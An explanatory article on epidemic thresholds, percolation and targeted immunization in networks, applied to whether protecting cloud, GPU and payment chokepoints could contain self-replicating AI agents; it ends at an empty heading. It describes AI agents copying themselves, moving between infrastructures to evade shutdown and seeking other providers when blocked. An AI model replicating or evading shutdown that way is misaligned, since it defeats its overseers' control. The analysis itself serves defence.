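# Targeted immunization of network hubs and compute chokepoints against spreading AI agents

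## Epidemic thresholds, hubs and chokepoints

Targeted immunization aims to stop an epidemic by protecting the best-connected members of a population instead of members picked at random. Around 2001, physicists working in network science found that in some networks random vaccination fails unless it covers nearly everyone, while protecting a small number of hubs, the members with far more links than average, can be enough. The same reasoning raises the question of whether protecting a few companies could stop AI agents that copy themselves.

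An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks with little human direction. Every additional copy needs a computer to run on, and usually somebody has to pay for it. So the obvious candidates for protection are cloud providers, firms that rent out GPUs (the chips that run most AI models) and payment services. In October 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warned that small AI models may be months away from being able to copy themselves on small devices. "A replicator like this would be challenging to shut down," the company said, according to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026). Whether the epidemic result helps depends on its exact content and its assumptions.

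### Two models of an epidemic

A network consists of nodes and the links between them. The nodes are people in a model of a disease and machines in a model of a computer virus, and a link is a contact through which one node can infect another. The degree of a node, written k, is its number of links. Angle brackets stand for an average over all nodes, so ⟨k⟩ is the average degree. A hub is a node whose degree is far above that average.

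Most work in this field uses two simple models, and *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (Pastor-Satorras, Castellano and colleagues, 2015) is the standard account of both. In the SIS model (susceptible, infected, susceptible), an infected node infects each healthy neighbour at one rate and recovers at another, after which it can be infected again. In the SIR model (susceptible, infected, removed), an infected node eventually becomes immune or dies, and cannot be infected again. An SIS infection can therefore persist at a steady level, as some computer viruses do, while an SIR infection always dies out, so what matters is how much of the network it reaches first.

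It is not obvious which of the two models suits AI agents. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) applies a model of this family to unsafe behaviour that passes between running sessions of AI agents, and a session that an operator has reset can become susceptible again. Similarly, after somebody deletes a rogue agent from a server, the server is susceptible again if the weakness that let the agent in is still there. The SIS model is then the better guide, while SIR fits if the owner has permanently fixed the weakness.

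Both models have the same control parameter, the spreading rate λ (lambda), which is the infection rate along a link divided by the recovery rate. At λ = 0.1, an infected node passes the infection along a given link an average of 0.1 times before it recovers.

### The threshold when all nodes are alike

Suppose that every node has about the same degree, ⟨k⟩. While the infection is still rare, nearly all the neighbours of an infected node are healthy. It has ⟨k⟩ links, each of which transmits λ times on average, so it produces about λ⟨k⟩ new cases in its lifetime. This is the reproduction number R, the average number of new cases that one case produces while cases are still rare:

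R = λ⟨k⟩

If R is below 1, each generation of cases is smaller than the last and the infection dies out. The spreading rate at which R equals 1 is the epidemic threshold, λ_c = 1/⟨k⟩.

The physicists Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Immunization of complex networks*, reach the same threshold from an equation for the share of nodes that are infected, ρ. With time measured in average recovery periods, it reads

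dρ/dt = −ρ + λ⟨k⟩ρ(1 − ρ)

The first term is recovery. The second multiplies the infected share ρ by the average number of links per node, the spreading rate and the chance that the node at the other end is healthy. When ρ is small, the last factor is close to 1, so the infected share grows or shrinks at the rate λ⟨k⟩ − 1.

Now make a randomly chosen share g of the nodes immune. An infected node finds a susceptible neighbour only a fraction 1 − g as often as before, so the reproduction number drops to R(1 − g). Setting this equal to 1 gives the critical immunized fraction, the smallest immune share at which the infection dies out:

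g_c = 1 − 1/R

Stopping an infection requires a fraction 1 − 1/R of the population to be immune, which is half for an R of 2 and 80% for an R of 5. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani checked the formula by simulating an SIS infection on a small-world network, a ring of nodes with some links rewired at random, in which nodes have fairly similar numbers of links. At a spreading rate of 0.25, the formula predicted that the infection would die out when the immune fraction reached about 0.36, and in the simulation it died out at about 0.385.

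An R above 1 makes a large outbreak possible but not certain. While there are only a few cases, they may all recover by chance before infecting anyone, as Pastor-Satorras and colleagues stress. This helps a little in containing something new, but only early on.

The same calculation works for copies of an AI agent, without a contact network. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model a population of agents that try to add more running agents while others get shut down or run out of money for computing. If each agent works alone, the population grows only when the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the number of agents a success adds, exceeds the share of agents lost in the meantime, which is the condition R > 1. If the agents cooperate, a larger group may succeed more often. R then rises with the size of the population, so agents that can't sustain a small population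 may be able to sustain a larger one. In the paper's illustration, a population of 16 shrinks and one of more than about 463 grows, with the same agents. Crawley and Tanaka picked the parameters to show the effect, so these numbers do not establish that any existing agents are near such a point. Still, the effect is a reason to be careful about applying a single fixed threshold to AI agents.

### What hubs do to the threshold

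R is an average, and the number of transmissions can vary widely between cases. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tracked the spread of harmful content among AI agents; no model copied itself. Of 318 infected agents in 12 runs, 53% never infected another, and the most active 20% accounted for 69% of transmissions. Some agents were infected too late to pass the content on, but even among those infected early enough, the top 20% caused 62% of transmissions.

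In a network, one source of such inequality is degree, the number of links a node has. A node with many links has many chances both to catch the infection and to pass it on. The averages used so far miss this because they treat the neighbour of an infected node as a typical node, which it usually isn't. If you pick a link at random and follow it to one of its ends, you are 100 times as likely to arrive at a particular node with 100 links as at a particular node with one. Infections travel along links, so they reach hubs far more often than the number of hubs would suggest.

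To put this into the mathematics, let ρ_k be the infected share among nodes of degree k, and let Θ (theta) be the probability that a randomly followed link leads to an infected node. Then

dρ_k/dt = −ρ_k + λk(1 − ρ_k)Θ

This is the earlier equation, written once for each degree. A link leads to a node of degree k with a probability proportional to kP(k), where P(k) is the share of nodes with degree k, so Θ is the sum of kP(k)ρ_k over all degrees, divided by ⟨k⟩.

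In a steady state the left side is zero, and solving for ρ_k gives λkΘ/(1 + λkΘ). Near the threshold Θ is very small, so ρ_k is close to λkΘ: a node's risk of infection is proportional to its degree. Put that back into the definition of Θ and a second factor of k appears:

Θ ≈ λΘ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩

Here ⟨k²⟩ is the average of the squared degrees. The exact version of the right-hand side bends downwards as Θ grows, so the two sides can meet at some Θ above zero only if the right side starts out steeper than the left. The infection therefore persists only if λ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ is greater than 1, and the threshold is

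λ_c = ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩

If all degrees are equal, ⟨k²⟩ equals ⟨k⟩² and the formula gives the old 1/⟨k⟩. The calculation is a mean-field model, which replaces a node's particular neighbours with an average over the network. Its reproduction number is R = λ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩, and random immunization must still cover a share 1 − 1/R of the nodes.

Two networks of 1,000 nodes, each with an average degree of 6, illustrate the size of the effect. In the first, every node has 6 links. In the second, 990 nodes have 5 links each and ten hubs have 105 each.

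| | Even network | Network with ten hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Average degree ⟨k⟩ | 6 | 6 |
| Average squared degree ⟨k²⟩ | 36 | 135 |
| Threshold λ_c | 0.167 | 0.044 |
| R at λ = 0.1 | 0.6 | 2.25 |
| Random immunization needed at λ = 0.1 | none | 56% |
| R at λ = 0.25 | 1.5 | 5.6 |
| Random immunization needed at λ = 0.25 | 33% | 82% |

An infection with a spreading rate of 0.1 dies out in the first network and becomes permanent in the second, although the average node has the same number of contacts in both. The hubs make up 1% of the nodes but hold 17.5% of all link ends. Random immunization mostly hits the other 99%, so it has to cover many nodes. Targeted immunization is appealing because making only the ten hubs immune would push R at λ = 0.1 back below 1.

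### Scale-free networks and the vanishing threshold

Ten hubs of equal size are a simplification to make the arithmetic easier. In many real networks, the number of links per node varies gradually, from many poorly connected nodes to a few very large hubs. Network scientists call a network scale-free if its degrees follow a power law, meaning that the fraction of nodes with k links, P(k), is proportional to k to the power of minus gamma. Very large hubs are more common when gamma is smaller. *Statistical Mechanics of Complex Networks*, by Albert and Barabási, collects early measurements of gamma. It was about 2.1 for links pointing to web pages and between roughly 2.15 and 2.5 for the Internet, depending on the survey and on whether the nodes were single routers or whole domains.

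The Barabási-Albert model is the best-known way to grow such a network. It starts with a few nodes and adds new ones one at a time, linking each to m existing nodes. The chance that an existing node receives a given link is proportional to its current degree, so nodes with many links tend to gain new ones faster. The resulting network has a power-law degree distribution with gamma equal to 3 and an average degree of 2m.

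In 2001, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* found that the SIS model has no threshold on networks of this kind. The reason is that ⟨k²⟩, the sum of k²P(k) over all degrees, keeps growing as larger networks add larger hubs. Its terms shrink only as 1/k when gamma is 3, and only as 1 over the square root of k when gamma is 2.5. The average degree ⟨k⟩ settles at a fixed value when gamma is above 2, so for gamma above 2 and at most 3 the ratio ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩ falls towards zero as the network grows. In an infinite network, any spreading rate above zero lets an infection persist, and random immunization fails unless it covers every node. *Absence of epidemic threshold in scale-free networks with connectivity correlations* proves that the SIS threshold still vanishes if hubs tend to link to other hubs or to avoid them.

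The 2001 work set out to explain why computer viruses lasted so long while infecting hardly any machines at a given time. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani examined records of 814 viruses from 1996 to 2000 and found that strains typically survived for 6 to 14 months, although antivirus software against them was available within days or weeks. Under the older theory, a virus can be both persistent and rare only if it is just above the epidemic threshold, and it would be a strange coincidence if every virus were. On a Barabási-Albert network, an infection can persist at low spreading rates, with an infected share of about 2exp(−1/(mλ)). With m = 3 and λ = 0.05, that is one node in 400. This explanation relies on an inference that the viruses travelled over a network shaped like the Internet, since nobody had mapped the contacts along which they really spread.

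Real networks have a finite number of nodes, which limits the size of their largest hub, so ⟨k²⟩ is finite and the threshold stays above zero. For a Barabási-Albert network of N nodes, the threshold is roughly 2/(m ln N), where ln is the natural logarithm. With m = 3 this gives 0.072 for ten thousand nodes, 0.048 for a million and 0.032 for a billion, against 0.167 for an even network with the same average degree. This decline is slow, but it is faster for smaller gamma. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani calculated in *Epidemic dynamics in finite size scale-free networks* that at a gamma of 2.5, a network of only ten thousand nodes has a threshold close to ten times lower than its even counterpart. Other limits on degree, such as the number of people one person can stay in touch with, also keep the threshold up. In practice, "no threshold" means a threshold much lower than the average degree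 would suggest.

The mean-field model treats all nodes of the same degree as interchangeable, as if the network were constantly reshuffling its links. *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks* (2010) found that on a network with fixed links, the SIR threshold falls to zero only if gamma is at most 3, as the mean-field model predicts, but the SIS threshold falls to zero even for larger gamma. In the SIS model, a hub and its neighbours can keep reinfecting each other, so a single big hub can sustain the infection for a long time. Immunity prevents this in the SIR model and raises its threshold somewhat. Hubs therefore matter in both models, but more in the SIS model. The more exact SIR formula that Pastor-Satorras and colleagues give, ⟨k⟩/(⟨k²⟩ − 2⟨k⟩), puts the thresholds of the two example networks at 0.25 and 0.049.

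### Hubs are not the same as chokepoints

The discussion so far concerns hubs, but the companies in the opening question may be chokepoints. A chokepoint is a supplier or service that a process must pass through and cannot easily replace. A wholesaler with ten thousand customers is a hub, but it is not a chokepoint if three rivals sell the same goods at the same price, because its customers could switch to them if it closed. A small firm with few links is a chokepoint if it is the only maker of a part that every car factory needs.

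Betweenness comes closer than degree to identifying chokepoints. It counts how many of the shortest paths between other nodes run through a given node, so a node with only two links has a very high betweenness if it joins two halves of a network. But betweenness describes the existing network and doesn't account for paths that would appear if someone closed that node. For suppliers, those new paths often matter most, and they can be measured by substitution, the share of blocked demand that moves to another supplier. If a provider serves 60% of a market and refuses a certain kind of customer, and 90% of those it turns away find another provider, total supply to such customers falls by 6%.

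In the formulas for immunization, immune nodes in effect leave the network together with all their links, as Pastor-Satorras and colleagues put it, and no new links form in their place. People do not usually look for a replacement when a contact turns out to be immune to measles, but an AI agent that cannot rent a server from one company may well try another. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) includes this ability in its definition of an AI system that pays for its own operation without a human sponsor. Such a system can move between infrastructures, which makes it hard for any single party to shut it down. It is also an open question whether a cloud provider is a node in the epidemic sense, since it does not catch anything from one customer and pass it to another.

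A self-copying agent may not need to pass through a data centre. In simplified tests at Anthropic, with some security steps removed, the language model GLM-5.2 and stronger models replicated from end to end, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). Because those steps were removed, the tests are weak evidence of what would happen on defended systems. The headline's warning still matters for chokepoints, because an agent that can run on small devices can avoid the cloud.

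There are two ways to protect a node. Removal takes it out of the network. Hardening leaves it working for lawful users but stops it from passing on the infection or, if it is a company, from serving the replicator. Vaccination is a form of hardening, since the vaccinated person still goes to work. The two are identical in the equations, but removing a large cloud provider or payment network would also cut off all its lawful customers, so hardening is the only realistic option for these nodes.

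Hardening is rarely perfect. If it blocks only a share e of the infections that would otherwise reach a node, then hardening a random share g of the nodes lowers the reproduction number to R(1 − ge). In the network with ten hubs, R is 2.25 at a spreading rate of 0.1, so perfect hardening has to cover 56% of the nodes to bring it down to 1. If hardening blocks only half of infections, the infection persists even when every node is hardened, because R falls only to about 1.13.

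## What happens to a network when its hubs are removed

Removal is the easiest kind of protection to study, because it needs no model of infection. Researchers delete nodes from a network and measure how well the rest stays connected. *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) reports two versions of this experiment. The researchers deleted nodes at random to imitate accidental failures ("errors"), and deleted them in order, starting with the best connected, to imitate an attacker who knows the network. They had sabotage and drug design in mind, but targeted vaccination works like the attack because its purpose is also to break up the network along which a disease travels.

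### Errors and attacks

Albert and colleagues built two model networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links, so that each node had 4 links on average. One was a random graph, where every pair of nodes has the same chance of being linked and most nodes have close to the average number of links. The other was a scale-free network grown by the Barabási-Albert rule, with a few large hubs. They first measured each network's diameter, defined as the average length of the shortest path between two nodes. In the scale-free network, deleting a random 5% of the nodes left the diameter unchanged, while deleting the most connected 5% doubled it. In the random graph, the choice of which nodes to delete made no substantial difference.

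Removing the most connected nodes first broke the scale-free network into small pieces once about 18% of the nodes were gone. Under random deletion, the largest connected cluster only shrank. Nodes dropped off one at a time, and the others stayed connected until very few remained.

Real networks broke up even sooner under attack. One was a map of the Internet with 6,209 domains, each a whole network of routers and computers. Deleting a random 2.5% of the domains had no effect on the diameter, but deleting the 2.5% with the most links more than tripled it. The network fell apart once about 3% of the domains, fewer than 200, had been deleted in this way. A sample of 325,729 web pages fell apart at 6.7%.

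The paper's figure for when the random graph breaks up, 28% for both errors and attacks, has not held up. Later theory gives 75% for random deletion. In their later review, Albert and Barabási say that the random graph also breaks up much sooner under attack. Attacks therefore do more damage than errors in both networks, and hubs make the difference much larger.

The diameter is an awkward measure because it becomes infinite as soon as two nodes have no path between them. Crucitti, Latora and colleagues, in *Efficiency of Scale-Free Networks*, avoided this by averaging the inverse of each path length, which is zero for a pair with no path. They found the same tolerance of errors and vulnerability to attacks, including in scale-free networks with many more triangles than the Barabási-Albert model produces.

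### The condition for a giant component

Percolation theory, a branch of statistical physics, explains these break-up points by describing which parts of a network stay connected when nodes or links disappear. The main question is whether the network has a giant component, a connected part that contains a sizeable share of all the nodes.

Since a link leads to a node of degree k with a probability proportional to kP(k), the average degree of the node you reach by following one is

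κ = ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩

where κ is the Greek letter kappa. One of its links is the one you came by, which leaves κ − 1 links to continue along. If κ is greater than 2, there is more than one way onward on average, and the number of nodes within reach grows with every step. If κ is less than 2, the search soon runs out of new nodes. A giant component therefore exists when ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ is greater than 2. Cohen, Erez and colleagues, in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*, built their theory on this condition in 2000, and credited Molloy and Reed with an earlier derivation. It assumes that the network is random apart from its degrees, and that loops are rare enough to ignore.

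Now delete a random share f of the nodes. A surviving node that had k links keeps each of them with probability 1 − f, since that is the chance that the node at the other end survived. The new averages are

⟨k⟩' = ⟨k⟩(1 − f)

⟨k²⟩' = ⟨k²⟩(1 − f)² + ⟨k⟩f(1 − f)

The last term is there because surviving nodes lose different numbers of links by chance. Dividing the second line by the first gives the new ratio, κ(1 − f) + f. The giant component disappears when this equals 2, so the critical fraction is

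f_c = 1 − 1/(κ − 1)

A shorter argument gives the same result. Before the removal, each step through the network led to an average of κ − 1 onward links. A share 1 − f of those links still work afterward, so the network holds together as long as (κ − 1)(1 − f) is above 1.

In a random graph with an average degree of 4, ⟨k²⟩ is 4² + 4 = 20, so κ is 5 and f_c is 1 − 1/4, or 75%. For the network with ten hubs in the previous section, κ is 135/6 = 22.5, so it breaks up only after about 95% of its nodes are deleted at random. The even network with the same number of links breaks up at 80%.

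In scale-free networks with a gamma of 3 or less, ⟨k²⟩ grows with the size of the network, which removes the epidemic threshold and also pushes f_c towards 100%. Cohen and colleagues took a gamma of 2.5 for the Internet and estimated κ as roughly the cube root of the number of nodes, or 100 for a million nodes. They concluded that more than 99% of the nodes in a network as large as the Internet would have to fail at random before it broke into disconnected pieces.

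That estimate relies on enormous hubs, with about 10,000 links in a network of a million nodes. In *Network robustness and fragility*, Callaway, Newman and colleagues studied networks with the same gamma in which degrees much above 100 are rare. These networks are still very robust, but they break up after random deletion of about 83% of their nodes instead of 99%. The difference is due only to the largest hubs.

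### Why deleting hubs works so quickly

*Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack* (Cohen, Erez and colleagues, 2001) extended the theory to attacks. Deleting the highest-degree nodes lowers κ in two ways. It caps the remaining degrees, which reduces ⟨k²⟩ sharply because the largest nodes contributed disproportionately to this average of squared degrees. The surviving nodes also lose their many links to the deleted hubs. For a gamma of 2.5 and a smallest degree of 1, the share of links lost is the cube root of the share of nodes deleted, so deleting the top one in a thousand nodes destroys a tenth of the links.

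Their formulas give the following values for a million nodes.

| Top nodes deleted | Largest degree left | κ with the cap alone | Links lost by surviving nodes | κ after both effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 100 | 0% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 10 | 10% | 9.1 |
| 1% | 22 | 4.6 | 22% | 3.9 |
| 5.6% | 7 | 2.6 | 38% | 2.0 |

Removing a random 1% of the nodes would lower κ only from 100 to 99. In a targeted attack, most of the fall in κ comes from removing the first 0.1% of the nodes, but the network does not break up until the attack reaches nodes with seven or eight links. Communication suffers well before then. Near the break-up, path lengths grow with the square root of the size of the largest cluster, rather than with its logarithm as they normally do.

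The formulas treat the degree as a continuous quantity, which overstates the number of links and the network's resilience. Callaway and colleagues solved the problem exactly by representing the whole degree distribution as a single function. They found that a giant component survives as long as the sum of k(k − 1)P(k), taken over the degrees still present, exceeds ⟨k⟩, where k, P(k) and ⟨k⟩ keep their values from before the attack. Before weighting by P(k), a node with 100 links adds 9,900 to this sum and a node with two links adds 2. At a gamma of 2.5, the network breaks up after about 2% of its nodes are removed, instead of the 5.6% given by the continuous approximation. For the scale-free model that Albert and colleagues attacked, the condition gives about 17%, close to the 18% in their simulations.

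Callaway and colleagues also showed that two seemingly conflicting claims about such networks are both right. Albert and colleagues had called the networks fragile because an attack has to delete only a small percentage of the nodes. Broder and colleagues had pointed out that the web keeps a giant component even after losing every page with more than a modest number of links. At a gamma of 2.7, removing the most connected 1% of nodes destroys the giant component, but by then no node with more than about ten links is left. In the simulated networks of ten million nodes, that 1% is 100,000 nodes, so a defender who could protect only the ten most connected would not come close to breaking up the network.

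*On Intentional Attacks and Protections in Complex Communication Networks* describes simulated attacks on a model of the Internet with 6,470 nodes. Attacks were far less effective if they missed the largest hub, which had 1,458 links. Removing nodes strictly in order of their number of links is not the most efficient way to break up a network. But finding the smallest set of nodes that would break it up is so hard computationally that practical methods only approximate it, according to Artime, Grassia and colleagues (2024) in *Robustness and resilience of complex networks*.

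### Networks with their hubs at the edge

The theory takes the degrees as given and assumes that the links are otherwise random. Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005), in *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet*, objected that engineers do not build networks that way. A router can handle many slow connections or a few fast ones, and long cables are expensive, so the core of a well-designed network consists of routers with few but fast links. Routers with very many links sit at the edge, where they gather the traffic of local users. Doyle and colleagues compared small networks with identical degrees, including one with its hubs in the centre and one with its hubs at the edge, modelled on Abilene, the backbone of an American academic network. The network modelled on Abilene could carry more than 100 times as much traffic, and losing one of its hubs disconnected only the users attached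 to it. Networks with the same degrees can therefore differ in how fragile they are. On a mailing list for network operators, sgorman1 (2005), in *Re: The Internet is not scale-free*, accepted that the scale-free model fails, but had seen no refutation of the empirical work on removing hubs. The objection also concerns routers, while the 3% result came from a map of real links between domains and did not assume random wiring. However, *Uncovering the Dependence of Cascading Failures on Network Topology* rewired three such maps and found that the degree distribution was not enough to determine how robust they were.

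Part of the disagreement is about what a network needs to do. Schwarze, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Structural robustness and vulnerability of networks*, argue that a claim about robustness has to specify the system, the property that should survive and the kind of damage. Doyle and colleagues measured how much traffic the network could still carry. In an epidemic, capacity matters less than whether a path exists, so percolation is a better fit.

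### From percolation to epidemics

Percolation theory has been connected to epidemics since its founding paper, which used blight spreading among the trees of an orchard as an example, as Hiraoka and Saramäki (2026) recall in *Disentangling epidemics and percolation*. Newman's *The spread of epidemic disease on networks* worked out the connection for networks with any degree distribution. Let T be the probability that an infected node passes the infection along a given link before it recovers. In the SIR model, each link gets at most one chance to transmit, because recovered nodes are immune. You can therefore decide in advance which links to keep, keeping each with probability T and deleting it otherwise. The outbreak will reach exactly the nodes still connected to the first case.

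A large outbreak is then possible only if the remaining links form a giant component. A newly infected node has κ − 1 links to pass the infection along, and each works with probability T, so the reproduction number is

R = T(κ − 1)

and the critical value of T is 1/(κ − 1). If infected nodes recover at a constant rate, T equals λ/(1 + λ), and this becomes the SIR threshold from the previous section. The critical immunized fraction for random immunization is again 1 − 1/R.

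In the worst case, an infection always transmits, so T is 1 and the critical immunized fraction is exactly f_c. Fragmenting the network therefore stops a large outbreak however contagious the infection is, but a less contagious infection can be stopped without fragmenting the network.

Removing hubs can stop an infection without breaking up the network. In the network with ten hubs, the other 990 nodes keep about four links each after the hubs are deleted, so users could still reach each other. But κ − 1 falls from 21.5 to 3.3, which raises the critical value of T from 0.047 to 0.30. At a spreading rate of 0.1, T is 0.09, and R drops from about 2 to 0.3, so the infection would die out.

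*Second look at the spread of epidemics on networks* (Kenah and Robins, 2007) showed that the correspondence is not exact when some nodes stay infectious longer than others, although Newman had believed it was. A node that stays infectious for a long time is likely to infect all its neighbours, so transmissions along its links are not independent. If every node has two neighbours, and half of the infected nodes recover at once while the other half infect both neighbours, an outbreak ends with the first case half the time. Percolation with T = 1/2 puts that chance at a quarter. Newman's model still gives the correct epidemic threshold and average size of a large epidemic, but it overestimates the chance that an outbreak grows into an epidemic, which is the safer error for a defender.

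Hiraoka and Saramäki found that an infection reaches more nodes than percolation predicts if the nodes that are easiest to infect are also the most likely to pass it on. Neglected computers could well be like this, easy to break into and slow to be cleaned. In simulations on a random graph of 10,000 nodes, the increase was slight, and weak correlations of any kind made almost no difference.

The correspondence also requires that the chances of transmission and recovery not depend on how the outbreak has gone so far. In computer networks, this condition fails when defenders notice an infection and start disconnecting machines, usually to their own advantage, or when an attacker changes methods after meeting resistance. The SIS model has no such simple correspondence, because a node can be reinfected and a link can transmit many times. Fragmentation still helps in that model, because an infection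 cannot cross between unconnected pieces and eventually dies out by chance in a small one.

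## How immunizing hubs restores an epidemic threshold

Immunization calculations for the SIS model start from the mean-field equations, because percolation theory does not cover that model. In *Immunization of complex networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani used these equations to compare three ways of choosing which nodes to protect: at random, with a probability that rises with degree, and in order from the most connected node down. They tested the results in simulations at a spreading rate λ of 0.25, on Barabási-Albert networks in which each new node brings m = 3 links. These networks have an average degree of 6, the same as the even network of the first section, where a third of the nodes must be immune to stop the spread at this rate.

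### Uniform and proportional immunization

Uniform immunization picks nodes at random and has to cover a share 1 − 1/R of them. With the mean-field value of R, the critical immunized fraction is

g_c = 1 − ⟨k⟩/(λ⟨k²⟩)

A Barabási-Albert network of N nodes has a threshold of roughly 2/(m ln N), so the formula gives 71% for ten thousand nodes, 81% for a million and 87% for a billion.

Random immunization still greatly reduces the number of infections, but it doesn't eliminate them. Making 80% of the nodes immune is equivalent to cutting λ from 0.25 to 0.05, at which about one node in 400 is infected at any time. In *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani interpret antivirus software as a form of random immunization, because a computer's protection depends on its user's willingness to keep it updated, not on how well connected the computer is. Viruses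 accordingly became rare but survived for months.

Proportional immunization protects a larger share of the nodes at higher degrees. Let g_k be the immune share among nodes with k links. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani choose g_k so that λk(1 − g_k) is the same at every degree, which makes the equations for all degrees identical, as if the network were even. The infection then dies out when this product is no greater than 1, which requires

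g_k = 1 − 1/(λk)

for nodes with more than 1/λ links, and no immunity for the rest. At λ = 0.25, nodes with up to four links need no protection. A fifth of the nodes with five links must be immune, half of those with eight, and 96% of those with 100. Averaging over the degrees of a Barabási-Albert network gives

g_c = (mλ)²/3

or about 19% in this case. The size of the network has dropped out of the formula, so even an infinite network now has a threshold.

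### Targeted immunization

Targeted immunization immunizes nodes in descending order of degree. Like the deletion of hubs that Cohen and colleagues analysed, it caps the degree of the remaining nodes and removes their links to the hubs. In a Barabási-Albert network, immunizing the top share g of nodes leaves susceptible nodes with at most k_t = m/√g links, and a share p = √g of all links lead to immune nodes. With m = 3, immunizing the top 1% therefore caps the degree at 30 and removes a tenth of the links.

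Write ⟨k⟩_t and ⟨k²⟩_t for the averages with the cap in place. The infection dies out when

(⟨k²⟩_t/⟨k⟩_t)(1 − p) + p = 1/λ

The left side is the average degree of a node reached by following a link, after both effects. It has the same form as the expression for random deletion in percolation theory, with p as the chance of losing a link. If g is small, the solution is approximately

g_c = exp(−2/(mλ))

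For m = 3 and λ = 0.25, this is about 7%, or about 8% if the last term, p, is kept when solving the equation. In a network of a million nodes, the average degree at the end of a link starts at 20.7 and has to fall to 4. Capping the degree at about ten links lowers it to 5.2, and the loss of links lowers it further, to 4.

That makes the loss of links look like a minor correction, but it saves a lot of immunization. Dezső and Barabási, in *Halting viruses in scale-free networks*, give the threshold for the cap alone, with all nodes above k₀ links kept healthy:

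λ_c = (k₀ − m)/(k₀ m ln(k₀/m))

Raising this to 0.25 requires a k₀ of about 5.5, which means immunizing 30% of the nodes instead of 8%. The higher figure would apply if every node that lost a link to an immune hub replaced it with a link to a susceptible node. Much of the benefit of targeting therefore depends on nodes not replacing the links they lose.

The advantage of targeting is largest when the infection spreads slowly, as the formulas show for a network of a million nodes with m = 3:

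| Immunization | Formula for g_c | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 − 2/(λm ln N) | 81% | 52% |
| Proportional | (mλ)²/3 | 19% | 3% |
| Targeted | exp(−2/(mλ)) | 7% | 0.13% |

### How well the formulas hold up

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani simulated networks of ten thousand to a million nodes, with half of the susceptible nodes infected at the start. Under uniform immunization, the infected share fell slowly, as predicted. Under targeted immunization, it dropped sharply, and a straight line through the last points reached zero with about 16% of nodes immune. The 16% figure is an extrapolation, but the infection did persist in runs with 14% immune. Targeted immunization therefore worked, but it took about twice as many immune nodes as the formula gives.

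Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani do not explain the gap, and the obvious explanations don't account for it. Treating degree as a continuous quantity makes little difference, since the same equation with whole-number degrees also gives about 8%. Mean-field theory also ignores correlations between neighbours. Boguñá, Castellano and Pastor-Satorras (2013) point out in *Nature of the epidemic threshold for the susceptible-infected-susceptible dynamics in networks* that the neighbour that infected a node is probably still infected, so one of the node's links is usually useless for spreading the infection further. Ignoring this should make the formula overestimate how much immunization is needed, but the formula underestimates it.

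As a control, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani repeated the simulations on a fully rewired Watts-Strogatz network, the small-world network for which they had found a critical fraction of about 38.5% under uniform immunization. Targeting did no better there, which they attributed to the small differences in degree. But degrees in this network range from three to about a dozen, and the equation for targeted immunization predicts that 24% should be enough. Yang, Ren and colleagues, in *Epidemic spreading and immunization with identical infectivity*, did find a moderate gain on a random graph, where targeting needed 23% and uniform immunization 35%, although in their model each infected node makes a fixed number of contacts. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's targeted simulations needed more immunization than the formula predicts on both kinds of network, so the cause is probably not specific to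 scale-free networks. It is safer to treat exp(−2/(mλ)) as an order of magnitude than as a coverage target. Even so, the 16% needed on the scale-free network is only a fifth of what uniform immunization needs there.

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani also ran the model on a real map of part of the Internet, with 6,313 nodes, 12,362 links and a gamma of about 2.2. Immunizing a random quarter of the nodes cut the infected share by less than half, while targeting hubs eliminated lasting infections after immunizing only a very small share of nodes. The map is a better fit for corrupted entries in the Internet's address directories, which pass between physically linked servers, than for email viruses, which can jump to any address. The researchers concluded that securing the Internet would take a global organization to protect a small set of high-traffic routers or domains, and that it was hard to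 see how such a body could work in a network that nobody runs.

Targeted immunization is less effective against an infection that spreads very fast. In *Targeted Quarantine Strategies Mitigate SIS-model Cyber Epidemics on Complex Networks*, Wong and Tai (2026) simulated malware with an infection probability of 0.15 per contact and a recovery probability of 0.03 per time step, which is a spreading rate of 5. Without quarantine, about 95% of the nodes were infected in the long run. Quarantining a small share of the best-connected nodes delayed the outbreak and lowered the infected share, but did not eradicate the infection.

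### Curing hubs faster

A defender may be unable to make hubs immune but still be able to clean them up quickly. Dezső and Barabási studied this case in the SIS model. An infected node with k links recovers at a rate proportional to k to the power of α (alpha), and can then catch the infection again. At α = 0 every node recovers at the same rate. A larger α means that the defender is better at finding and treating hubs, and perfect targeting corresponds to an infinite α. For an infinite Barabási-Albert network, they derived the threshold

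λ_c = αm^(α−1)

where λ is now the infection rate divided by the recovery rate of a node with a single link. Simulations with 10,000 nodes agreed closely.

With m = 3 and α = 0.5, the threshold is about 0.29, so an infection with a λ of 0.25 dies out. The bias toward hubs is fairly mild here, since a hub with 100 links recovers less than six times as fast as a node with three. A defender who misses some hubs and mistakes some smaller nodes for hubs can therefore succeed.

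However, part of the improvement comes from more curing overall. At α = 0.5, the average node recovers 2.3 times as fast as a node with one link. If λ is measured against the average recovery rate instead, the threshold is 0.125, and no α raises it above 0.167, the threshold of an even network with the same average degree. Both values are well above 0.048, the threshold of a million-node network with no bias toward curing hubs. Dezső and Barabási emphasize that any positive α produces a threshold, but a very small α is of little practical use. At α = 0.1, the formula gives 0.037, which is below the 0.048 that a million-node network already has because of its finite size.

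A biased policy requires the defender to respond faster at the hubs, but it may need fewer cures in total. At λ = 0.75, an unbiased policy required about 0.43 cures per node in each time step. This number fell quickly as α rose, because fewer nodes were infected.

### Hubs as reservoirs of infection

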